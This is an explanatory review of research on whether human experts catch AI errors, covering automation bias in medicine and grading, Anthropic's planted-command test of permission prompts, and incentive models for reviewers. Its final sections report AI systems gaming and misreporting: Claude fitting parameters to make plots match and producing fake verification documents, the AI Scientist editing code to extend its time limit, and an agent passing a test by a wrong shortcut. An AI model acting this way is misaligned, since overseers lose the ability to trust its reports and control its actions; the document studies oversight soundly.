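The decline was faster and more extreme than a hospital is likely to see. It also always came in the same order, so participants may have been tired by the end. In the last block, the researchers paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something had broken. The mismatch might have confused people, though it did not lower the accuracy of the answers they gave before seeing the AI's. A doctor would also know a real patient's other symptoms, which might expose some errors.

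### How much does experience help?

Doctors were following incorrect advice from computers long before today's AI. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites research from 2004 in which experienced physicians examining mammograms failed to overrule such advice in 33% to 48% of cases.

A 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, directly compared radiologists with different levels of experience. Twenty-seven radiologists assigned 50 mammograms to BI-RADS categories, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks, with suggestions from a fictitious AI product that they believed was new and real. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were correct, radiologists at every level chose the right category about 80% of the time. When the suggestions were wrong, the inexperienced radiologists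 chose correctly 20% of the time, the moderately experienced 25% and the very experienced 46%.

The success rate more than doubled with experience, but even the best group was wrong more than half the time. These figures may somewhat understate how often radiologists rejected the AI's advice, because BI-RADS has several categories and a radiologist could reject the AI's choice and still pick a wrong one. The fictitious product was also wrong far more often than a tool in clinical use, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers.

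Experts did better when the mistakes came from a real product. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists look for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans. Each radiologist read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with commercial AI software and once without. In half the scans, the software had marked at least one harmless structure as an aneurysm. The inexperienced radiologists were certain there was no aneurysm at these spots in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only seven of 30 with it. The very experienced radiologists were certain in 19 of 30 readings both times.

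This result is encouraging, but with only three radiologists at each experience level, it is weak evidence that experience can stop false alarms from misleading people. The software made the inexperienced radiologists suspect healthy arteries, but it also helped them find all of the real aneurysms, compared with 69% without it.

Cancers that the AI misses are another kind of omission that is hard to catch, because nothing on the screen points to them. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI. The median reader found 71% of the cancers the AI had missed when working unaided, but only 39% when using the AI. The sample of readers was small, and the researchers had deliberately chosen many cases with AI errors, but the drop suggests that readers took the absence of a mark as a sign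 that no cancer was there.

### One dangerous command among many routine ones

For the largest experiment, a coding study, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to supervise its agent, Claude Code. They worked in an environment set up for the study rather than on their own projects. Partway through each session, a permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did not run the dangerous command, because only the displayed text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what behaviour the study was measuring.

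Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked the command. Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers blocked six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, or about 5%. Using both would have raised the total blocked from 937 to 943, so on these figures a person clicking through prompts adds almost nothing to a good automated check.

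About 17% of testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session blocked it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered at least 50 prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this compares different people, not the same people over time. The gap may arise because people stop reading once approval becomes a habit, or because those who reached 50 prompts clicked through fastest from the start.

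The artificial setting probably lowered the catch rate. Testers have little reason to protect a throwaway environment, and programmers may read more carefully when their company's database is at risk. Knowing they were being evaluated may have made testers more careful, however. But even if programmers on their own projects were four times as likely as the testers to block a dangerous command, they would still miss almost half of them.

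In the comparison with auto mode, Anthropic doesn't report how often either side blocked harmless commands, so auto mode may have caught more dangerous commands partly by blocking more commands overall. Anthropic also built auto mode, commissioned the test, and used the result, along with the 97% approval rate, to justify a change that lets customers leave its agents working for longer. The evidence would be much stronger if an outside group repeated the experiment with its own dangerous commands and counted the harmless commands each side blocked.

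Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. Seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions where users approved actions manually, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users choose their own mode, so people doing riskier work may have preferred manual approval. The harm was also graded by a language model rather than a person.

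### Call workers who overruled a faulty score

The best evidence that experts can reject bad machine advice comes from a software fault at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. In 2016, the hotline introduced a tool that used official records to give each reported family a risk score from 1 to 20. Call workers saw the score and decided whether to send someone to investigate. Officials later discovered that the fault had been feeding the tool wrong information, often zeros in place of the true values, so some families received the wrong score.

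In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated what the risk scores should have been for 11,802 referrals and compared them with the workers' decisions. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and around 30% of the rest. When social workers visited the families whose risk the tool had underestimated, they opened a case for more than half of them, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that band.

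Workers were less successful at catching scores that were too high. The tool marked the families with the highest scores for mandatory investigation, and a worker who disagreed needed a supervisor's approval to override the mark. Workers sent investigators to 66% of all marked families and to 57% of those marked by mistake. They therefore overrode 43% of the mistaken marks, only somewhat more than the 34% of all marks that they overrode. Among families scored below this top level, workers showed little sign of spotting inflated scores.

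The workers had several advantages over the doctors in the experiments. They could hear the call and open the family's records, which were still correct even though the fault had damaged the tool's inputs. A radiologist, by contrast, usually looks at the same image as the AI. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that the workers had learned to judge cases before the tool was introduced, and had time to look at the records.

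The workers may not have noticed any errors. A worker who relied mostly on the call and the records would appear to correct the tool whenever its score was badly wrong. The workers did take the score into account, since they investigated 71% of the riskiest families after the tool was introduced, up from 58% before. An error here also means only that the tool showed a different score from the one it should have, and even the correct score might have been a poor guide to the child's safety. Many of the errors were small. But unlike any laboratory experiment, the study observed trained people making real decisions about children, without knowing that anyone would later study how they handled faulty scores.

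### Breast screening in practice

Mammography trials measure how well radiologists and AI perform together when the AI works normally, rather than how often radiologists catch its errors. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the software sent low- and intermediate-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and gave the radiologists decision support as they read.

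Sánchez reports that radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and had 44% less reading work. If relying on the software had made them overlook many cancers it missed, more women should have developed symptoms before their next screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) counted these "interval" cancers in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Sánchez reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The confidence interval runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it.

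False alarms didn't increase either. The ASCO Post's *Interval cancer rate with AI-supported mammography screening* reports that radiologists in both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. If the software raised false alarms, radiologists must have dismissed enough of them to keep the total from rising.

Results from ordinary clinics in Germany were similar. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* covered 463,094 women and 119 radiologists. With AI, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it. They also called slightly fewer women back for further tests, 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3. Because the radiologists chose when to use the AI, the two groups of women may have differed in ways that affected the results.

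These trials are compatible with the fall from 71% to 39% in the eye-tracking study, because a tool can make reviewers worse at catching its errors but better at their job overall. For example, if an AI misses the cancer in ten of 100 women with breast cancer, the eye-tracking figures suggest that unaided radiologists would find about seven of those ten, and radiologists using the AI about four. If the AI's marks help radiologists find at least four more cancers among the other 90 women, they still find more cancers in total.

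A good screening result also doesn't have to come from radiologists checking the AI. In another prospective study, ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result. The AI acted as a third reader, and scans it scored highly went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged them. Because the AI could not influence the radiologists' first reading, the radiologists and the AI could each catch what the other had missed.

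### Why these results don't give one catch rate

The table gives the main results for cases in which the machine, or the advice attributed to it, was wrong.

| Study | Reviewers | How often the advice was wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qazi and colleagues | 44 physicians with AI training | 3 of 6 cases | Scores 14 points lower than with sound advice |
| Gaube and colleagues | 138 radiologists | 2 of 8 cases | About 50% correct |
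| Schlicker and colleagues | 48 physicians and final-year students | 10 of 10 cases in the last block | 58% correct |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | 12 of 40 cases | 20% to 46% correct, rising with experience |
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | 1 planted command per session | 14% blocked |
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | Child-welfare call workers | Varied, through a software fault | 43% of mistaken marks overridden, compared with 34% of all marks |

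An average of the last column would be misleading because the numbers measure different things. Qazi and colleagues gave partial credit for good reasoning, so a physician could lose points without accepting the error or gain some while accepting it. Someone guessing at random would be right half the time about heart sounds and much less often about BI-RADS categories. An average weighted by the number of participants would mostly reflect the results of Anthropic's testers, who far outnumber the doctors.

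A hospital or company would also need to know how often experts override the AI when it is right, which a catch rate leaves out. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a review of research on clinicians using AI, found that researchers measure accuracy much more often than whether clinicians agreed with the AI's recommendations. In the first block of the heart-sound study, wrong overrides must have outnumbered the errors participants caught.

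The catch rate also depends on which errors the researchers choose. In the chest X-ray study, wrong advice did relatively little damage in one of the eight cases. It did far more in two others, where the abnormality was behind the heart or at the top of the lung. Doctors often miss disease in those places even without misleading advice. Replacing those two X-rays with easier ones would have raised the catch rate with the same radiologists.

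## Why do skilled reviewers miss errors?

Reviewers miss errors for several reasons, and only some involve failing to see what is wrong. They may have stopped expecting errors, or have too little reason to look closely. They may notice a problem and still accept the machine's answer, or be convinced by a fluent explanation of that answer. Each cause needs its own remedy. For example, teaching reviewers to recognise errors won't help those who already recognise them but accept the answer anyway.

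### Rare errors

In signal detection theory, the number of errors a reviewer catches depends on both their ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones and their threshold, which is how suspicious an output has to look before they flag it. Two equally skilled radiologists may have different thresholds, with one flagging every faint shadow and the other only obvious masses.

Imagine scoring how suspicious each output looks to a particular reviewer. Correct outputs score 0 on average and wrong ones score 3, and both vary around their average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The two curves overlap, so no threshold separates them perfectly. If a missed error and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold that leads to the fewest mistakes is

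threshold = 3/2 + ln((1 − *e*)/*e*)/3

where *e* is the error rate and ln is the natural logarithm. The threshold rises as errors become rarer, because a slightly odd output is then more likely to be a correct one that happens to look odd.

| Error rate | Best threshold | Errors caught | Correct outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 93% | 6.7% |
| 5% | 2.5 | 70% | 0.7% |
| 0.5% | 3.3 | 40% | 0.05% |

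The reviewer is equally skilled in all three rows, yet the catch rate falls by more than half. If a missed error were 199 times worse than a false alarm, the best threshold at an error rate of 0.5% would drop back to 1.5. Out of 10,000 outputs, the reviewer would then catch 47 of the 50 errors but also flag about 665 correct outputs. About 14 out of 15 alarms would be false, and few people would keep raising alarms for long at that rate.

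In laboratory searches, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and psychologists attribute much of this to a higher threshold. Fading attention, the problem behind Bainbridge's half-hour limit on effective watching, is separate. It makes people worse at noticing anything, which in this model brings the two curves closer together. If the average score of wrong outputs fell from 3 to 2 while the threshold stayed at 3.3, the catch rate would drop from 40% to about 10%. Losing skill through lack of practice would have the same effect.

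Researchers have to count false alarms as well as catches to tell these causes apart. A higher threshold reduces both, while fading attention in this model reduces only the catches. Anthropic's testers blocked the dangerous command less often after 50 prompts, but without a count of their false alarms, the drop could have either cause. A tired reviewer needs a break, while one whose threshold has risen needs either more frequent errors, which can be achieved by seeding them, or a stronger reason to avoid missing them.

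### Accepting an error in plain view

Automation bias can lead a reviewer to leave an error in place even when it is easy to see. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw one student's work in a familiar subject, a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, and a checklist showing which of the answer's five parts were correct. The checklist showed either four correct parts, which made the fair mark 8 and the suggestion too harsh, or one correct part, which made the fair mark 2 and the suggestion too lenient. The researchers randomly attributed the suggested mark to either a colleague or an AI system, and measured the gap between the teacher's own mark and the fair one.

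| Suggested mark | Average gap, colleague's mark | Average gap, AI's mark | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 points | 1.58 points | 0.30 more with AI (0.10 to 0.50 more) |
| Too lenient | 1.93 points | 1.81 points | 0.11 less with AI (0.63 less to 0.41 more) |

Teachers corrected harsh marks less fully when they thought an AI had given them. The paper's headline figure is that their final marks were 22% further from the fair mark, after adjusting for teachers' characteristics. In the plain averages, the difference is only 14%. Both differences are small compared with the original three-point error. Teachers who thought a colleague had given the harsh mark still ended up 1.38 points from the fair one, so most of the gap was not due to the AI label. However, no teachers marked the work without a suggestion, so some of that gap may reflect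 their own strictness.

For lenient marks, the label made no significant difference. Goulas and colleagues write that teachers overrode the lenient AI and returned to the fair grade, but their grades were still 1.8 points away from it on average. The lenient result is imprecise enough that its confidence interval includes an effect larger than the one for harsh marks, although the paper reports a statistically significant difference between the two scenarios.

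The teachers who deferred to the AI rated it as less able, less fair and less responsible than a human colleague. "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant," Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*. If she is right, warning reviewers that AI is unreliable may not change what they do.

The researchers suggest that a harsh mark made the AI look rigorous and therefore competent, though this explanation is less well established than the effect of the label itself. In their statistical analysis, perceived ability accounts for 73% of that effect. But they asked about ability only after the teachers had seen the mark and graded the work, so teachers may have adjusted their opinions to fit their decisions. The paper also reports that teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague even when the mark was harsh, which is hard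 to reconcile with the idea that they deferred to it because they thought it more able.

The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology. The estimates for different groups overlap, so this is weak evidence that such people are worse reviewers, but it doesn't suggest that they are better ones. In the chest X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues, the AI label made no significant difference. Reviewers tend to accept suggestions from any source, and the AI label probably strengthens that tendency only slightly, and only in some tasks.

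### Seeing the AI's answer first

If reviewers are drawn towards any suggestion, thinking before they see one might help. Xu, Hu and colleagues tested this in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025) with 153 primary care physicians and 623 people without medical training. The physicians named up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph of a skin condition, while the lay participants decided whether a mark was a melanoma or a harmless mole. Some participants answered before seeing the AI's suggestion, and others saw it along with the photograph. Everyone answered twice for each photograph, so a second look alone couldn't explain the results.

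When the AI was wrong, both physicians and lay people did worse if they had seen its suggestion first. Xu said physicians deferred most strongly when the first thing they saw included an explanation written by a language model. Xu's comment appears in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, where Columbia DBMI, the lead author's department, describes the published study.

The heart-sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues found no such benefit from answering first, perhaps because the researchers had told participants that the AI was 96% accurate. The skin study, which did find a benefit, was much larger, so answering first probably helps. But it can only help reviewers who are willing to keep their answer when the AI disagrees.

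### Explanations that persuade whether or not they are right

An AI's explanation should help a reviewer, because bad reasoning should reveal a bad answer. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*. They gave 257 medical students in China 15 written patient cases. For each case, the students divided 100 points among five drugs based on how likely each was to be the right choice, then saw a recommendation from OpenAI's GPT-4o and divided the points again. A random half of the students also saw the AI's reasoning. The recommendations were right 73% of the time.

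Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when the AI was wrong. The explanations misled the students even though they had all committed to an answer beforehand.

Khanna and colleagues argue that skilled reviewers miss errors because a language model writes equally fluent explanations for right and wrong answers. An unsure colleague tends to hesitate or hedge, so people have learned to treat a confident explanation as a sign that the answer is right. Students who saw a wrong recommendation with an explanation changed their minds about as much as would be justified if the AI were 79% accurate. A system trained to please its judges might write even more convincing explanations.

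Showing the AI's uncertainty didn't solve the problem. Some students saw a single recommended drug, while others saw two with probabilities, such as 70% for one and 30% for the other. When the AI was wrong, adding an explanation made students do 3.1 points worse with the single recommendation and 6.6 points worse with the probabilities. Explanations most hurt capable students who had been appropriately unsure. These students did 12.4 points worse when the AI was wrong, perhaps because they had no firm answer of their own to weigh against a plausible argument.

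Explanations still raised overall accuracy by about three points because the AI was usually right. On these figures, they would raise accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 44% of the time. A hospital could therefore have good reason to provide explanations even though they make its doctors worse at catching the AI's errors.

The lay people in the skin study followed the same pattern. A wrong suggestion lowered their accuracy by 14.6 points without an explanation and by 21.1 with one from a language model. A right suggestion raised it by 8.6 points without an explanation and by 13.4 with one. The physicians seemed much more resistant, and their accuracy held up even when a wrong answer came with a convincing explanation. Xu interprets this to mean that experienced doctors can test an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced people treat it as part of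 the evidence.

That is plausible, but without the AI, the physicians' first choice of diagnosis was right in only 11.5% of cases, so following a wrong suggestion would usually have replaced one wrong answer with another. A fairer test of their resistance to wrong suggestions would use conditions they normally diagnose correctly.

### Failing to learn from results

A reviewer who trusts an AI too much at first might learn to trust it less by seeing how its advice turns out. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave 223 doctors that opportunity in two experiments. Each doctor treated 60 imaginary patients who had an invented disease. An AI had classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The doctor decided whether to give each patient the drug and then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The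 classification was meaningless, because the drug worked equally well, or equally badly, in both groups.

In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The doctors gave it to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100, where the correct answer was 50 for both groups. Their ratings averaged 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others.

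The doctors' own decisions made the AI's false classification look true. They treated more of the "highly sensitive" patients, so about 65% of that group recovered, compared with about 48% of the other group. A doctor who only noticed which group did better would have concluded that the AI was right. To discover the mistake, the doctor had to compare the treated patients in the two groups, and then do the same for the untreated patients. That was difficult because the average doctor left only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated.

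In the second experiment, with 118 doctors, the drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The doctors still gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, when the correct answer was zero. The evidence was easier to find this time, because the average doctor left about 19 "low-sensitivity" patients untreated and could see that about 13 of them recovered anyway.

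It is doubtful that the AI label caused these mistakes, since no group of doctors received the same classification from a person. The researchers had earlier found similar results among members of the public without describing the classification as AI-based. In the first experiment, the doctors' opinions of the AI's reliability also didn't predict how they treated patients. People generally find it hard to learn what a treatment does when they mostly see patients who received it.

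The experiments were also much simpler than medical practice. The doctors, recruited online, knew nothing about the patients except the AI's label. Vinas and colleagues point out that doctors are trained to follow tested classifications unless they have a strong reason to doubt them, and nobody had told these doctors that the system was experimental. A doctor in a hospital would have more clues that something was wrong, but would also wait longer to see results and might never learn what happened to some patients.

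A reviewer who acts on an AI's advice often loses the chance to find out whether the advice was wrong. If a bank rejects every applicant its software rates as risky, for instance, its staff never see which of them would have repaid a loan. Reviewers in this position can't learn from experience how much to trust the system unless someone occasionally tests its advice by acting against it.

### Trusting the AI too much and too little

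Reviewers can also give AI too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. The researchers measured accuracy by agreement with the combined judgement of five chest specialists. By that measure, the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing the AI's predictions moved the radiologists' estimates closer to the AI's, but did not improve their accuracy on average.

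The AI's predictions helped in some cases and did harm in others, which the average didn't show. They helped when the AI was confident that a disease was absent, and did harm when it was uncertain. They also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but hindered those who had been confident, usually correctly, that nothing was wrong.

To explain this pattern, the researchers estimated how the radiologists combined the AI's evidence with their own. Their model works with the logarithm of the odds, because independent pieces of evidence can then be added together. In simplified form it is

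final log-odds = 0.26 × evidence from the AI + 0.88 × radiologist's own log-odds

An ideal reasoner would give its own evidence and the AI's a weight of 1 each, but would count only the part of the AI's evidence that was new. The radiologists instead gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its full weight. They also treated it as independent of their own, even though they and the AI had looked at the same image.

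If one patient in ten has a certain disease, the odds are 1 to 9. A radiologist sees a shadow that multiplies the odds by six, which makes the probability 40%. The AI's estimate is based only on the same shadow, so it is also 40%. It adds no information, and the radiologist should stay at 40%. A radiologist who treated the AI's estimate as independent evidence and gave it full weight would multiply the odds by six again and reach 80%. At the weight of 0.26, the radiologist would reach 52%, which is still too high.

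Now suppose that the image tells the radiologist nothing either way, but the AI detects a subtle pattern that multiplies the odds by 36. The radiologist should move from 10% to 80%. At the weight of 0.26, the radiologist would move only to 22%. (Both examples give the radiologist's own evidence full weight, to keep the arithmetic simple.)

The same radiologist therefore trusts the AI too much when it repeats what they already know and too little when it has found something new. Telling them to trust the AI less would reduce the first error but worsen the second. Knowing when the AI's evidence overlaps with their own would help, but a probability alone doesn't show this.

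Agarwal and colleagues' result is compatible with the experiments in which doctors followed bad advice. Researchers will mainly see people trust an AI too much if its advice is mostly wrong, and too little if it is highly accurate. In the heart-sound experiment, where the AI went from good to useless, the same participants made both mistakes. Even people who give the AI's evidence little weight can also be led to the wrong answer when a decision is close.

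The weights are averages across radiologists, about 48% of whom became more accurate with the AI. The estimates also depend on the model's assumptions about what each radiologist had seen in the image, which nobody can observe directly. But the experiment directly showed the main result, that a more accurate AI did not make radiologists more accurate on average. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to combine the evidence properly, most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone.

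### Paying people to stay attentive

Checking an AI's work takes effort, and when the AI is very accurate, the reviewer rarely finds an error. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call the resulting problem the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Wharton's summary of their argument, *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general version of this result in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*.

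In Yin and colleagues' model, a reviewer can either submit the AI's answer unchanged or make an effort to check it. With more effort, the reviewer catches a larger share of errors, but each further improvement takes more effort than the last. The employer cannot see the effort, only whether the final answer is correct. The reviewer knows how often the AI is wrong and chooses the level of effort that best balances pay against effort. The model also assumes that reviewers never change a correct answer to a wrong one and that pay can't be negative.

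Suppose the employer pays a reward for each correct answer. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, checking affects the reward only in those cases, so raising the catch rate by one percentage point raises the chance of a reward by 0.05 percentage points. If the AI is wrong 0.5% of the time, the gain is ten times smaller, so the reward has to be ten times larger to justify the same effort.

Suppose that catching a fraction *d* of errors takes effort that the reviewer values at *d*²/2 dollars per answer, so that catching 80% takes 32 cents' worth of effort. If the AI's error rate is *e*, the reviewer will choose that level only if the reward per correct answer is 0.8/*e* dollars. That is $16 when the AI is wrong 5% of the time and $160 when it is wrong 0.5% of the time. The employer pays nearly all of this for answers that the AI got right by itself.

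More complicated pay schemes don't remove the problem, but they might reduce it. Yin and colleagues prove that if rewards are proportional to accuracy, pay must grow at least in proportion to 1/*e* as the error rate *e* falls. They prove that pay must still grow without limit under any scheme based only on accuracy, including bonuses for long runs of correct answers, but the minimum they establish rises much more slowly. For a reviewer who cares only about average pay, it is proportional to the logarithm of 1/*e*. When the error rate falls from 5% to 0.5%, the first minimum rises tenfold and the second by only about 77%.

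The assumption that pay can't be negative matters a lot. If the employer in the example could fine the reviewer $160 for each missed error, the fine would provide the same incentive as a $160 reward, but the reviewer would rarely have to pay it. A fee of 48 cents per answer would cover both the effort and the average fine at either error rate. Few people would accept a job that paid 48 cents per answer and could cost them $160. But doctors and engineers face a similar risk, since a serious oversight can lead to a lawsuit or the loss of a licence. The paradox should therefore be most severe for people paid by the piece to check AI output, who have little else at stake.

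Yin and colleagues propose paying reviewers a bonus for each seeded error they correct. In the example, seeding 5% of answers and paying $16 per correction would lead reviewers to catch 80% of errors, at an average cost of 64 cents per answer. That cost stays the same however accurate the AI becomes, because the reviewer's chance of a bonus depends on the seeded errors. Ordinary spot checks lack this advantage, since the AI will usually have got the checked answer right without the reviewer's help.

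Seeding errors works only if reviewers can't tell the seeded errors from real ones. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing mistakes the AI has made before, which look natural but are limited in number. Bonuses for corrections may also encourage reviewers to override the AI when it is right, a risk the model leaves out.

According to Wharton, managers could also delay adopting better AI, let it work alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* presents a related model of hiring, in which a better algorithm can worsen the combined results of recruiter and algorithm because recruiters make less effort. A more attractive option is an AI with predictable strengths and weaknesses, so that reviewers know where to concentrate.

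Bonuses have had mixed results in experiments. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), bonuses aimed at the cases where human judgement was most useful improved the joint performance of people and AI, but also increased mental load, and people completed fewer tasks. Agarwal and colleagues offered some of their radiologists a chance of a $120 bonus for accuracy and found no significant difference. A bonus can lead reviewers to look harder at an X-ray, but it doesn't help them work out how much of the AI's evidence they have already counted.

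## Can an expert check long, technical work done by AI?

An expert can check long, technical work by AI, but checking may take days and requires tests that don't rely on the AI's own account of the work. In most experiments so far, reviewers judged one answer at a time, but a physics calculation or a large program has hundreds of steps, and a mistake in any of them can make the result wrong. Suppose a calculation has 300 steps, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, and a reviewer catches 80% of the errors. If the steps are independent, the chance that no error survives is 0.998³⁰⁰, or about 55%. The finished work can also look right when the method is wrong, and examining the result more closely won't reveal that.

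### Supervising Claude on a physics paper

In December 2025, the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz spent two weeks getting Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 to produce a research paper in quantum field theory. He described this in March 2026 in Anthropic's *Vibe physics*. He allowed himself only text prompts. He couldn't edit Claude's files or paste in his own calculations, but he could paste in calculations by other AI models.

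When electrons and positrons collide, they produce a spray of particles. The C-parameter is a number that describes the shape of that spray, and theory predicts how often each value should occur. The curve of these predicted frequencies has a kink, called the Sudakov shoulder, where the usual approximations give nonsense. The paper was meant to correct the prediction there. Schwartz considered this a suitable project for a second-year graduate student.

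Schwartz first gave the whole task to the leading models in one prompt, and they all failed. He then had three models draw up a plan of 102 smaller tasks, which Claude worked through. After three days, Claude had a 20-page draft with professional-looking equations and plots that matched expectations. Schwartz found problems when he read the draft closely.

A term containing the logarithm of 3 looked wrong to Schwartz. When he pressed Claude about it, Claude admitted to "masking the problem". He investigated further and found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots match instead of looking for the errors that made them disagree. Agreement between a theory and a simulation is normally good evidence for both, but it isn't evidence for either if someone has adjusted one to fit the other.

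The draft also had a plot with an uncertainty band, which shows how far the prediction could be off. Schwartz had asked for a band that combined three sources of uncertainty. Claude decided that one was too large and dropped it, then adjusted the curve to make it smoother. Schwartz writes that the plots were "too good", and he then realised he would have to check every step himself. The correct plot in the final paper looks similar to the faked one, so a reviewer could not have relied on appearance to tell them apart.

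Claude also reported checks that it hadn't done. When Schwartz asked it to confirm that its formulas agreed with simpler, known results, it repeatedly produced "verification" documents containing coefficients that were nowhere in the paper. In the draft, Claude stated without derivation that one quantity grew in proportion to another, but when Schwartz told it to start again from scratch, it found that the relationship was quadratic. It also tended to stop looking after finding one error, so Schwartz had to keep asking it to check until it found nothing new.

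The most serious error was in the factorization formula, which splits the calculation into parts that physicists can work out separately. Everything later in the paper depended on this formula. Claude had copied it from a different physical system without adapting it, and because it looked natural, even Schwartz missed the mistake at first. Correcting it took one short prompt that identified the wrong part and told Claude to derive it from first principles, but Schwartz needed hours to confirm that this part was the problem.

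Other AI models helped with the checking, but they missed some of the same errors. Schwartz had GPT and Gemini check Claude's detailed calculations, and he took agreement among all three as a good sign. He still found a few places where all three had missed the same terms. None of them could correctly apply a standard procedure for removing infinities, which left a stray log(4π). Models trained on much the same textbooks probably don't make independent mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

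Schwartz spent about 50 to 60 hours supervising the project, which went through 110 drafts and 51,248 messages. That is about four seconds per message, so he can't have read them all. He did closely read the paper and the calculations behind it. He estimates that the project would have taken him three to five months without AI, or roughly 500 to 900 working hours, so supervising took about a tenth of that time.

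He succeeded partly because he had deliberately chosen a problem he was confident he could solve himself, so he could notice when a single logarithm looked wrong. He knew the standard cross-checks in his field. For example, a prediction should not depend on an arbitrary scale that physicists introduce for convenience, and it should reduce to known results in simpler cases. Claude could do each check in about five minutes, but he had to tell it which checks to do. Each check exposed mistakes in the equations or the code. He also read the whole paper, including the parts that looked finished.

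The account lists only the errors that Schwartz found, so it can't show what share of all the errors he caught. Other physicists are now using the paper, and a follow-up project is comparing it with experimental data, which may expose any remaining errors.

Much stronger models have appeared since. *AI and Chiral Fermions*, a post on a physics blog, describes a later paper by the particle theorist Nathaniel Craig, who was visiting OpenAI. Craig proposed a strategy and refined it over several rounds with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and outside experts, and Astra led the resulting proof. Schwartz's experience is therefore a poor guide to how often current models make such mistakes. But if the remaining mistakes are fewer and subtler, an expert may need longer to find each one.

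### Right answers from the wrong method

Biologists have run into similar problems. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, describe fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests how well AI agents do ordinary research tasks. They attribute the failures they saw to a "goal-plan-execution gap". A person gives an agent a goal, and the agent turns it into a plan and carries it out with tools, often changing the plan along the way. At each stage the agent makes choices that the person never specified, so what it does can drift away from what the person wanted.

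In one task, an agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The proper method was to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the group. The agent instead used one fly to represent the group. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the allowed margin and the agent passed. The lead researcher called the answer "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

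Testing the agent on more data would make the shortcut less likely to pass by luck. If one fly gave an acceptable answer for one group in five, the shortcut would pass on all three of three unrelated groups only once in 125 attempts.

Passi and Singh's other example of a shortcut comes from the AI Scientist, a system that the company Sakana AI introduced in 2024 to automate research. Its developers had limited how long each experiment could run. When experiments took too long, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A reviewer who saw only the results might never have known, since an experiment that runs past its limit can still produce correct data.

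Catching shortcuts therefore requires looking at the agent's work as well as its answer, but the record of that work can be very long. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Reading the messages would take about half an hour.

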